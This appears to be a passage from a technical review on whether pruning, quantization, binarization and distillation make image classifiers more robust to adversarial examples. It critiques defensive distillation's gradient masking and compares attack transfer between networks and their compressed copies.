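The plain binary network did far worse against an attacker who had only a rough imitation of it than against one who had its actual weights, so the white-box column alone makes binarization look like a better defence than it is. Galloway and colleagues traced part of the problem to the logits, which in a smaller version of the network were about four times larger than usual. If the logit of the correct class leads by 10, the remaining probability is about $e^{-10}$, or 0.00005. If it leads by 40, the remainder is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. A computer using 32-bit numbers then stores the probability of the correct class as exactly 1, and the term for that class disappears from the gradient.

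They corrected this by multiplying the activations in the hidden layers by a small learned number. The scaled network had the same binary weights and better clean accuracy, but only 16% accuracy under the white-box attack, about the same as the full-precision network. The unscaled network's large gain had come from the size of its logits. Under the transfer attack, both binary networks did worse than the full-precision one, though on CIFAR-10 the scaled network was close, at 21% compared with 22%.

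Galloway and colleagues had more success with randomness. They redrew the binary weights in one layer each time the network ran. After 100 iterations of a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to force one particular wrong answer, a random network with 64 filters kept 71% accuracy, while nearly every full-precision network had fallen to zero. After 1,000 iterations its accuracy was 38%, so the shorter attack had stopped too early. Lin and colleagues object that random weights produce random gradients, which give a false sense of security. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws at each step, and the reported results don't show how much accuracy would remain after that. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* presents attacks designed specifically for networks with binary weights and activations.

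### Which gains survive stronger attacks

Only small gains in robustness have survived testing so far. Light pruning sometimes adds a few percentage points of accuracy under PGD attacks, and moderate sparsity somewhat increases the size of the perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack needs to succeed. Both effects could come partly from the extra training that pruned networks receive. Training the original network for the same number of additional epochs and attacking both networks again would test this.

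The robustness gains from hashing and from removing filters or layers on CIFAR-10 are unconfirmed because they were measured with FGSM and other attacks weaker than PGD. The gains from hashing are more doubtful because the hashed networks' gradients shrink, which is a known sign of gradient masking. The fair tests for random binary networks are attacks that use averaged gradients and attacks designed for binary networks, such as those in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018).

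AutoAttack would be a suitable test for all of them, but most of these studies appeared before its release in 2020, and the two pruning studies from 2021 used other attacks. Later work has partly moved on to a different problem. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024), a survey and benchmark, covers pruning methods designed for robustness, not whether ordinary pruning also makes a network robust. The most useful experiment on ordinary pruning would run AutoAttack at budgets as small as those of Merkle and colleagues, where the original network keeps some accuracy under attack.

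## Distillation as a defence and as a way to shrink a network

Pruning and quantization alter the weights of an existing network, whereas distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate a teacher. In ordinary distillation the student is smaller than the teacher, but in defensive distillation it has the same architecture and is meant to be harder to attack.

Defensive distillation does not shrink the network, so its failure is not direct evidence about the role of surplus parameters. But it led to the claim that distilling a network protects it, and anyone who tests the robustness of a smaller student network has to rule out the fault that made this claim look true.

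### Temperature and soft labels

A classifier turns its logits $z_i$ into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, divide the logits by a temperature $T$ first:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. If two classes have logits of 5 and 0, the first gets a probability of 0.993 at $T=1$ but only 0.62 at $T=10$. These probabilities are called soft labels when they are used as training targets. For a badly written 7, a teacher network might assign a probability of 0.6 to seven and 0.4 to one, from which the student network can learn that the two digits look alike.

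In ordinary distillation, engineers compute a finished teacher's soft labels at a high temperature, train the smaller student to match them at the same temperature, and then run the student at $T=1$. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the student at the teacher's size and also trained the teacher itself at the high temperature. Their procedure has four steps:

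1. Train the teacher on the true labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record its probabilities for every training image at that temperature.
3. Train a student with the same architecture on these soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and deploy the student.

They expected soft labels to stop the student from fitting its training images too tightly, so that its output would change more smoothly around them. They supported this by differentiating the softmax with respect to an input value $x_k$:

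$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_k} = \frac{1}{T}\,p_i\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_k} - \sum_l p_l \frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_k}\right)$$

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes this derivative smaller. Papernot and colleagues supposed that the weights would retain the lower sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1.

Their tests seemed to support this. They used JSMA, the attack that changes only the most influential pixels, and let it alter at most 112 input values. For each of 100 test images, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes. The table shows how often they succeeded.

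| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distilled, $T=1$ | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distilled, $T=5$ | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distilled, $T=20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distilled, $T=100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed clean accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points. At $T=1$, it did little to stop the attack on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded slightly more often than before. Imitating the teacher was therefore not enough, and the protection appeared only as the temperature rose.

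### Why the attack stopped working

The derivative calculation fails because training changes the logits. At $T=100$ the loss depends on $z/100$, so the logits must be about a hundred times larger to give the same probabilities. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits on MNIST added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in one distilled at $T=100$.

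Suppose an ordinary network's logit for the correct class is 5 higher than its next highest logit. Training at $T=100$ widens this gap to about 500. While the temperature stays at 100, the softmax divides the gap by 100, so the second class still gets a probability of about 0.0067, as in the ordinary network. At $T=1$ the second class gets $e^{-500}$, or about $7\times10^{-218}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about $1.4\times10^{-45}$, so the computer stores 0 for the second class and exactly 1 for the correct class, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero. This happens for any gap above roughly 103, which corresponds to a gap of just over 1 in the ordinary network.

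This is gradient masking, and the original measurements already showed signs of it. Papernot and colleagues found that the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at $T=100$, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. They interpreted the tiny gradients as smoothness. They also reported an average confidence of 81.06% at $T=20$, counting each misclassified image as zero. Clean accuracy was 81.39%, so confidence on correctly classified images must have averaged about 99.6%, which leaves almost no gradient.

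Changing the temperature leaves every prediction the same, just as rescaling a model's logits did for Croce and Hein. The student therefore misclassifies the same altered images at $T=1$ as at $T=100$.

The same account explains why training on smoothed labels gave little protection. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on labels of 0.9 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong one, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time. A network can match these labels with a logit gap of only $\ln(0.9/0.01)$, or about 4.5, so if they trained it at the normal temperature, its logits stayed small and its gradients remained usable. Papernot and colleagues suggested a different explanation, that smoothed labels lack the information about which classes resemble each other.

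### How Carlini and Wagner broke the defence

Papernot and colleagues had written that it was unclear how an attacker could adapt to defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner adapted JSMA by dividing the distilled network's logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restored the gradient. With two further small changes, the attack forced the class they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images at $T=100$, changing about 36 pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, with about 45 pixels changed. These results show that the 0.45% success rate came from a fault in the original attack, but they don't prove that distillation did harm, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the modified attack to the distilled network.

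Their second paper, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, which bypasses the softmax and works on the logits directly. In the version that forces a target class $t$, the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\| + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\; 0\Big)$$

where the logits are those of the altered image $x+\delta$. The gradient of the second term does not vanish when the logits are large, because a difference between logits grows with them and never passes through an exponential. The attack searches for the constant $c$ that best balances the two terms, which also takes care of the change in scale.

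All three versions of the attack, each for a different norm, succeeded on every image tested, with and without distillation. The table gives the average perturbation size for random target classes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The $l_0$ rows give the number of altered pixels.

| Dataset and norm | Ordinary network | Distilled, $T=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $l_0$ | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, $l_2$ | 1.76 | 2.2 |
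| MNIST, $l_\infty$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_0$ | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_2$ | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, $l_\infty$ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ distances rose by about 80%. They don't report variation between training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to chance. Either way, the distances remain small. An $l_\infty$ perturbation of 0.023 is about 6 brightness steps out of 255, within the common budget of 8, and it forces one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

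They also repeated the temperature experiment. JSMA's success rate again fell rapidly as the temperature rose. Under their own $l_2$ attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. If raising the temperature had made the networks smoother, this distance should have grown.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the distilled network without using its gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network, modifying each one until the target class led by a chosen margin. With a margin of 40, all of the examples also fooled the distilled network. A margin of 20 was enough for nearly all to transfer between two ordinary networks, so distillation made transfer attacks somewhat harder but did not prevent them.

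Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against FGSM, a result that remains unexplained. Vanishing gradients would explain it, but dividing the logits by $T$, which should have corrected them, did not make FGSM succeed, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why. Their explanation of why the original JSMA fails when it uses logits instead of probabilities is also incomplete. They argue that the attack gives too much weight to changes in irrelevant classes and that larger logits magnify this error. But JSMA ranks pixels by a product of logit gradients, and multiplying all the logits by 100 would not change that ranking. Distillation must have changed something besides the scale, but it did not remove the adversarial examples, since the stronger attack found one for every image. By 2017 the inventors agreed that attackers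 could evade the defence. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) attributes this to transfer attacks and gradient masking, and proposes a revised version of the defence.

### Smaller students that see only clean images

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) tested distillation into a smaller network. The student was MobileNetV2, with about 2.3 million parameters, and the teachers used either ResNet18, with 11.2 million, or a WideResNet, with 46.2 million. The student's training included no attacked images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between a network's outputs for clean and attacked versions of an image.

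| Teacher | Teacher: clean | Teacher: robust | Student: clean | Student: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary training | 94.75% | 0.0% | 93.53% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 76.54% | 44.46% | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet, adversarial training | 84.41% | 45.75% | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 85.6% | 21.69% |

A student distilled from an ordinary teacher had four fifths fewer parameters and about one percentage point lower clean accuracy than the teacher, and it had no measurable robustness. This is evidence against only a strong version of the surplus-parameter hypothesis, because both networks had zero measured robustness and a small gain or loss would not have been detected.

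The second row is more surprising because the student kept 38.21% robust accuracy although it had trained on the same clean images as the student in the first row. Only the teacher's soft labels differed, so they must have carried information about how to respond to inputs near the images as well as to the images themselves.

Large logits are unlikely to explain this result. In ordinary distillation, only the student's training to match the teacher uses a high temperature, so the teacher's logits have their usual size, and a student that matches them has logits of about the same size. When Goldblum and colleagues varied the temperature from 1 to 100, robust accuracy rose only from 35.44% to 38.65%. Gradient masking like that in defensive distillation would have produced a much steeper rise.

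The student seems to become more robust when it is trained on the teacher's outputs for more inputs. Without the usual random flips and crops of the training images, its robust accuracy was 32.05%. Adding images that fool the teacher brought it to only 38.33%, hardly above the figure for flips and crops alone.

The WideResNet teachers passed on much less robustness. The student of the adversarially trained one was eight points more accurate than its teacher on clean images but forty points less robust. This may be because a large teacher classifies its own training images correctly and confidently, so its soft labels for them differ little from the true labels. Goldblum and colleagues did not test this, but in another experiment they trained a student of the robust ResNet18 teacher on a mixture of the two losses, with weight $\alpha$ on imitation and $1-\alpha$ on the true labels. At $\alpha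 = 0.95$, with the same architecture and images, clean accuracy rose from 76.86% to 91.58% and robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 9.65%. Giving the true labels 5% of the weight was enough to make the student more accurate and less robust, as one would expect if some of the most useful patterns in the data are non-robust features.

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the student failed to imitate its teacher. The WideResNet teacher had 59.9% clean accuracy and 28.36% robust accuracy, while the student had 25.54% and 1.30%.

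### Adding attacks to the student's training

Goldblum and colleagues then brought attacked images into the student's training, in a method they call adversarially robust distillation (ARD). It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\alpha T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S^T(x+\delta),\,F^T(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,L\big(S^T(x),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $S^T$ and $F^T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities at temperature $T$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The perturbation $\delta$ comes from a PGD attack on the current student. Training therefore moves the student's output on the attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean one. In most of the experiments $\alpha$ is 1, which removes the second term.

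| Training of the MobileNetV2 student | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| ARD, ordinary ResNet18 teacher | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| ARD, adversarially trained ResNet18 teacher | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD, TRADES WideResNet teacher | 82.63% | 50.42% |

ARD also fixed the failure on CIFAR-100, where the student reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to its teacher's 28.36% and above the 22.80% from adversarial training alone. The gain on CIFAR-10 persisted under a longer attack of 1,000 PGD steps, with 49.98% for the student of the TRADES teacher and 46.51% for the network trained without a teacher. Goldblum and colleagues did not report results for a gradient-free attack, and AutoAttack did not yet exist.

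Most of this robustness comes from training the student on attacked images. In the row with the ordinary teacher, the teacher had no robustness to pass on, yet its student reached 44.61%. Replacing it with a robust teacher added fewer than six points. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) similarly describes adversarial training as the real source of robustness and distillation as an efficient way of transferring it.

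Some students were more robust than their teachers, but not because they were smaller. Distilling a ResNet18 into another ResNet18 with ARD raised robust accuracy from 44.46% to 51.21%. The teacher may also have been easy to improve on, because it was less accurate and less robust than the adversarially trained MobileNetV2, a network a fifth of its size.

The main practical benefit of distilling on clean images alone is speed. Training MobileNetV2 this way from the TRADES teacher took about 5 hours on one graphics card, compared with about 41 hours for either adversarial training or ARD.

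### When a more robust teacher does not help

Later methods still attack the student but change what the teacher contributes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several. RSLAD uses the teacher's soft labels for both clean and attacked images. MTARD uses two teachers, one for clean accuracy and one for robustness. AdaAD uses the teacher's output on attacked images in the search for the perturbation. Another method relies partly on the student's own predictions, in case the teacher's are unreliable. The most recent method, in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looks near each image for a second altered version on which the teacher does at least as well as on the original, and trains the student with both. Li and colleagues report consistent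 gains over earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies distillation to certified robustness, which requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction.

These methods still depend on the teacher. A more robust teacher often fails to produce a more robust student, and sometimes produces a less robust one. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) links this to the share of the student's adversarial examples that also fool the teacher. When few of these examples fool the teacher, a confident teacher makes the student's training unstable.

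In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) propose a cause. They trained 60 models for each of four architectures, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified even at their most robust. Among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, they found 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the largest WideResNet. They call these images robustly unlearnable for the given architecture. The counts also support Mądry and colleagues' expectation that robust classification takes capacity.

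A large teacher may give confident answers on images that its student cannot learn robustly. Lee and Chung analyse this in a model with two classes. Let $q$ be the teacher's probability for the correct class and $m$ the student's score in favour of it. The student's loss is

$$q\log(1+e^{-m}) + (1-q)\log(1+e^{m})$$

which is smallest at $m = \ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. If the teacher is undecided, $q$ is 0.5 and the best score is 0. A student that cannot detect the relevant feature already gives that score, so it has nothing to learn from the image. If $q$ is 0.99, the best score is about 4.6. The student can approach it only by memorising noise peculiar to that image, and Lee and Chung prove that in their model the memorised noise eventually overwhelms the robust feature the student had learned.

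The proof assumes that the student cannot detect one feature at all, a stricter limit than any known in real small networks. Still, Lee and Chung report that in real image classifiers, a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images strongly indicates how robust its student will be. Their students trained on attacked images, so their account may not apply to the failures that Goldblum and colleagues saw with clean images.

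### What a student takes over from its teacher

These experiments support, at most, the claim that a student learns its teacher's input–output behaviour, including some of its sensitivity to small changes, as far as the training images reveal that behaviour. The best evidence is that the same small architecture, trained on the same clean images, had 0.0% robust accuracy in one case and 38.21% in another. The number of parameters cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases.

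The contrast is large, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one study, on one dataset, with PGD as the attack, and far less robustness transferred from the WideResNet teachers. Many functions agree with a teacher on its training images but disagree with it on slightly altered ones, so a close match on clean images guarantees little about robustness.

For ordinary teachers the evidence is weaker still. A MobileNetV2 trained on the true labels without attacks would presumably also score close to zero under PGD at this budget, so the student's 0.0% does not show that it inherited its weakness from the teacher rather than acquiring it from the data. A better test is whether the perturbations that fool the teacher fool the student more often than they fool a network of the same size trained without a teacher.

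## Whether attacks carry over between a network and its compressed copies

A direct attack can show that a compressed network has adversarial examples, and a transfer attack can show whether the examples that fool the original network also fool the compressed one. If a perturbation computed on the original also fools its pruned copy, the sensitivity it exploits has survived pruning, so the deleted weights were not necessary for that sensitivity. The surplus-parameter hypothesis predicts that such perturbations will often fail on the pruned copy.

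A successful transfer attack proves that the compressed copy is vulnerable, even if gradient masking protects it from attacks computed from its own weights. The copy may still be vulnerable if the transfer attack fails, because other perturbations could fool it.

### Three pairings of attack and target

Several later studies build on one from the University of Cambridge, in which Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, compressed two small image classifiers. LeNet5 has 431,000 parameters and classifies MNIST digits with 99.36% accuracy. CifarNet has 1.3 million parameters and reaches 85.93% on CIFAR-10. The study covers three scenarios:

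- The attacker computes adversarial examples on a compressed network and uses them against that same network. Someone who buys a device and extracts its model could do this.
- The attacker computes them on the original and uses them against a compressed copy. A company that compresses a publicly available network runs this risk.
- The attacker computes them on a compressed copy and uses them against the original. For example, a malware author could study the compressed detector in an antivirus program and learn how to evade the manufacturer's full-size one.

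They used a form of magnitude pruning in which a deleted weight can return if it grows large enough during retraining, and they quantized activations as well as weights. After each compression they retrained LeNet5 for 350 epochs and CifarNet for 300, which was long enough for the remaining weights to move away from their original values.

All three attacks were iterative. One repeated the FGSM step 12 times, another used the gradient's size as well as its sign, and the third was DeepFool. Zhao and colleagues chose attacks that transfer poorly because they wanted a lower bound on how much of the vulnerability remains after compression.

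They also measured how often DeepFool examples transfer between two uncompressed networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. The rate was 7% for LeNet5 and 60% for CifarNet. Since independent LeNet5 networks share few of these examples, if a pruned copy shares many with its original, pruning must have preserved them. For CifarNet, much of the transfer to a pruned copy could arise because both networks learned the same task from the same images. These transfer rates can't be compared directly with the results for compressed copies, which are accuracies under attack.

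### The effect of density and bit width

Adversarial examples transferred in both directions between the original network and its pruned copies as long as pruning was light. When very few nonzero weights remained, examples computed on the pruned copy stopped working on the original, but the copy's accuracy on clean inputs also fell sharply. This loss of transfer is weak evidence that pruning removed the vulnerability, because a network that has partly lost the ability to do the task is a poor guide to how the original does it. The paper's conclusion states that attacks from heavily pruned networks do work against the original, but this contradicts its results section, which is more reliable because it describes the measured curves.

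In the other direction, the pruned copies' accuracy on adversarial examples computed on the original network rose slightly as density fell. It peaked at Zhao and colleagues' "preferred density", where clean accuracy is just about to fall, and then dropped along with clean accuracy. Transfer to a lightly pruned network is only mild evidence against the surplus-parameter hypothesis, because a copy with half its weights removed may still have far more than it needs. At the preferred density the copy has few parameters to spare, so the peak there is the most favourable result for the hypothesis. But the protection was small even there, which is hard to explain if surplus parameters are the main cause of the weakness.

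Quantization above 8 bits made almost no difference to transfer. At 4 bits, transfer became somewhat harder in both directions, except for one attack on LeNet5. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the narrower range of values, not to coarser rounding. Their 4-bit format has one bit for the integer part and three for the fraction, so it caps large weights and activations.

Suppose two pixels have weights of 2.4 and 1.2 in the original network, and the quantized copy cannot store values above 1. Both weights become about 1 in the copy. An attack such as DeepFool changes pixels in proportion to their influence, so when it is computed on the copy, it changes both pixels by about the same amount, although the first has twice the influence in the original. Clipped weights explain the loss of transfer less well for iterative FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient. Clipping does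 not change a weight's sign, so for FGSM the loss probably comes from clipped activations or from the many weights that 4-bit rounding sets to zero.

DeepFool also had trouble finding effective examples on the quantized networks themselves. It searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and that change may be too small to push an activation to the next rounding level.

### Pruned filters and an oversized budget

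Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, tested larger networks and removed 10–50% of their filters. PGD examples made on ResNet50, a 50-layer network, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 7.8%. Pruned copies scored between 7.1% and 8.3% on the same examples with each of three pruning criteria. The researchers conclude that pruning neither improves nor harms robustness.

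The nearly identical figures are less informative because the PGD budget was 0.3. On the usual 0-to-1 pixel scale, that is almost ten times the common CIFAR-10 budget and lets every pixel change by up to 76 brightness steps. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10% accuracy, and every network scored at or below that. The same examples also worked on architectures that share no weights with ResNet50.

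The Carlini–Wagner examples were much weaker and showed the differences between the networks more clearly. The table shows accuracy on examples made on ResNet50, where the compressed copies were pruned by the $l_2$ norm of their filters.

| Network tested | Clean | Carlini–Wagner examples | PGD examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, unpruned | 78.1% | 68.3% | 7.8% |
| ResNet50, 10% pruned | 80.6% | 71.4% | 7.5% |
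| ResNet50, 30% pruned | 82.0% | 72.7% | 7.5% |
| ResNet50, 50% pruned | 70.4% | 60.4% | 8.3% |
| MobileNet, unpruned | 79.2% | 78.5% | 12.5% |
| DenseNet121, unpruned | 83.3% | 83.0% | 11.5% |
| VGG19, unpruned | 79.6% | 78.5% | 8.6% |

The Carlini–Wagner examples lowered the accuracy of the unpruned ResNet50 by 9.8 percentage points, that of its pruned copies by 9.2 to 10.0, and that of the other architectures by about one point or less. The perturbations therefore carried over almost completely to the pruned copies but hardly at all to other architectures, which suggests that the copies inherited something specific from the original network.

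That conclusion is tentative for two reasons. First, DeepFool examples showed no such gap. They cut ResNet50's accuracy to 37.1% and that of the other three architectures to between 41.0% and 43.3%. Neither attack had a fixed limit on perturbation size, however, so DeepFool's perturbations may have been larger. Second, it is unclear whether the examples came from the same network that Vora and colleagues pruned. In their tables they call the source the base model, but in their threat model the attacker has only a substitute trained on the same dataset. If they used a substitute, the gap reflects shared architecture rather than inherited weights.

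Removing 10% of the filters using a geometric-median criterion, which targets filters that resemble the others, raised accuracy on PGD examples from 7.4% to 18.3% for MobileNet and from 7.1% to 18.4% for DenseNet121. Accuracy did not rise this way for ResNet50 or VGG19. At 20% pruning, the gains disappeared. If surplus parameters caused the weakness, removing more of them should have preserved or increased the gains.

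Vora and colleagues never recomputed the attacks on the pruned copies. This matters mainly for the two outliers, where pruning may have moved the adversarial examples without removing them. Perturbations made on other networks already brought the accuracy of most copies close to zero. Vora and colleagues also trained the unpruned networks for only 10 epochs, which explains the low clean accuracy and why further training after pruning often raised it.

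### Measuring transfer against a direct attack

A fairer test recomputes the attack on every network and compares borrowed perturbations with the network's own. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, did this for networks that read electroencephalography (EEG) signals, the electrical activity that electrodes on the scalp pick up, and predict which of four movements a person is imagining. They define transfer efficiency as

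$$TE = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}}$$

where the three terms are the target network's accuracy on clean inputs, under borrowed perturbations and under a direct attack. A value of 1 means that borrowed perturbations do as much damage as the network's own.

The experiments used data from nine people, two architectures, and PGD with 20 steps and five random restarts. With a budget of 0.005, the direct attack reduced the accuracy of EEGNet, the more compact architecture, to 22.83%. Accuracy under attack was 23.60% after magnitude pruning removed half its weights, and 22.57% after 8-bit quantization. Clean accuracy was between 57% and 59% in all three cases. Pruning 70% of the weights reduced clean accuracy to 25.96%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so this network's 24.01% accuracy under attack is not a sign of robustness.

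The table shows transfer efficiency at the same budget. The second architecture is ShallowConvNet.

| Copy and direction | EEGNet | ShallowConvNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original to 50% pruned | 0.963 | 0.897 |
| 50% pruned to original | 0.928 | 0.904 |
| Original to 8-bit | 0.994 | 0.979 |
| 8-bit to original | 0.997 | 0.996 |

Pruning weakened transfer in both directions, for both architectures and for all nine people, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. For EEGNet, the lowest transfer efficiency was 0.928, which means that perturbations made on a pruned copy leave the original with about 25% accuracy, instead of the 23% left by perturbations made on the original itself.

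Rehman and Shafique also compared the gradients of each pair of networks at the same inputs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was 0.921 between EEGNet and its pruned copy and 0.998 between EEGNet and its 8-bit copy. A first-order attack follows the gradient, so networks whose gradients point in nearly the same direction should share most of their adversarial examples. However, the relation between gradient similarity and transfer did not hold consistently across individual people, and Rehman and Shafique do not claim that one causes the other.

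This is the best-controlled evidence that compression can preserve a network's accuracy on clean inputs without changing how vulnerable it is or most of the directions in which it is vulnerable. But the evidence comes only from small networks and noisy signals, so the result may not hold for large image classifiers.

A network and its compressed copy do not have exactly the same vulnerabilities. *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) presents an attack that searches for inputs on which the two disagree. The paper reports that this attack is only 1.7–3.6% worse than PGD at fooling the copy and 1.9 to 4.2 times more likely to do so without fooling the original. An attacker can therefore find and exploit the differences between the networks, although ordinary attacks mostly exploit weaknesses they share.

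### Vision transformers, patches and small devices

Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022), in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, extended the Cambridge experiment to DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet. They attacked pruned and distilled models with universal perturbations, which are single patterns added to every image. Perturbations computed on the original transferred well to the pruned models, though less well as pruning increased. They also transferred well to models that share weights between layers and learn from the original by distillation, although these models resisted attack better than the originals.

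The pruning in this study discards uninformative image patches, called tokens, as the network processes them, rather than deleting weights. This saves computation but leaves the network the same size, so the result does not test whether surplus parameters cause vulnerability. The quantization result is also weak. The software could not compute gradients through the 8-bit models, so Parekh and colleagues tested them with rotations, salt-and-pepper noise and blending with random noise. The 8-bit models were more vulnerable to these than the original model, but such distortions are very different from small, optimised perturbations.

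*Pruned but Not Protected*, the later essay on this work, adds that adversarial examples often transferred better between a transformer and its compressed versions than between distinct architectures. That would be evidence that the compressed versions inherit the original's weakness, but the paper describes only attacks between the originals and their compressed versions, so it does not support the comparison.

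Adversarial patches, small squares that an attacker places on an image, also still work after quantization. They fall outside the usual definition of adversarial examples because the change is plainly visible. In *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2025) made patches on a 32-bit ResNet-20 and tested them on ResNet-56, a deeper network with separately trained weights. The patches succeeded 84.17% of the time at 32 bits and 75.21% at 2 bits. On VGG-19, a different architecture, the rates were 78.82% and 70.21%, so the weakness evidently does not depend on the networks having the same weights.

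A second type of patch survived less well on VGG-16. Its success rate fell from 95.71% at 32 bits to 48.90% at the lowest precision, so Guesmi and colleagues' general claim that success stays above 70% is too strong. They also found that low precision weakened attacks with small pixel changes. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, a network trained for low precision kept 52.64% accuracy, compared with 3.21% for the full-precision version. A gain that large should be checked with transferred perturbations to rule out gradient masking.

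Attacks on real low-power hardware provide similar evidence. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports that adversarial examples made on substitute networks work about equally well on 8-bit devices and on full-precision models. Elsewhere it states that the attack weakens at full precision and presents this as proof of a flaw specific to quantized hardware. Both statements can hardly be true of the same attack.

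### Compression that blocks transfer

Attacks can fail to transfer even when clean accuracy stays high. In *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020), Matachana, Co and colleagues computed universal perturbations on an 18-layer ResNet and nine compressed versions of it, then tested each one on all ten networks. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and limited the perturbations to 10 brightness steps.

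The timing of pruning made a large difference. Some versions were pruned after training, by removing the least active 30% of one block. Perturbations computed on these versions harmed the original network as much as its own perturbations did. Other versions were pruned during training, by removing 10% of the filters in every layer with a method that lets removed filters return. On CIFAR-10, perturbations from these versions were only about half as harmful to the original.

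The CIFAR-10 result is hard to interpret because pruning during training also reduced clean accuracy from 94.02% to 79.51%. SVHN provides better evidence because two of the versions pruned during training stayed close to the original's clean accuracy of 97.26%. The one trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, reached 96.82%, and the one trained with cutout, which hides a random square of each image, reached 97.11%. Perturbations transferred poorly both to and from these two versions, but both were still vulnerable to perturbations computed on their own weights.

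These networks were pruned while they were learning, so they resemble separately trained networks rather than ordinary compressed copies. Two separately trained networks may share few adversarial examples even without pruning, as the 7% figure for LeNet5 shows. Matachana and colleagues did not include a second uncompressed network trained from a new random start, or an uncompressed network trained with mixup or cutout, so we cannot tell how much of the loss of transfer comes from pruning.

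Their transfer tests also showed that the apparent robustness of the quantized CIFAR-10 networks came from gradient masking. Perturbations computed on these networks fooled them on 54–63% of images, but perturbations computed on the original network or on networks pruned after training fooled them on at least 67%.

O'Brien Weiss and colleagues designed a pruning method specifically to block transfer. Greedy Adversarial Pruning makes PGD examples on the original network and computes, for each weight $\theta_n$, the gradient of the loss on those examples:

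$$g_n = \sum_{(x,y)} \frac{\partial L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)}{\partial \theta_n}$$

The method deletes the weights with the highest positive gradients and trains the rest for another 40 epochs. The tests covered four architectures at compression ratios from 2 to 32, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When weights were ranked across the whole network, the pruned copies classified most of the original's adversarial examples correctly, and their accuracy on these examples was never far below their accuracy on clean inputs. But when PGD attacks were computed on the copies themselves, neither this method nor any conventional one gave enough robustness to serve as a defence.

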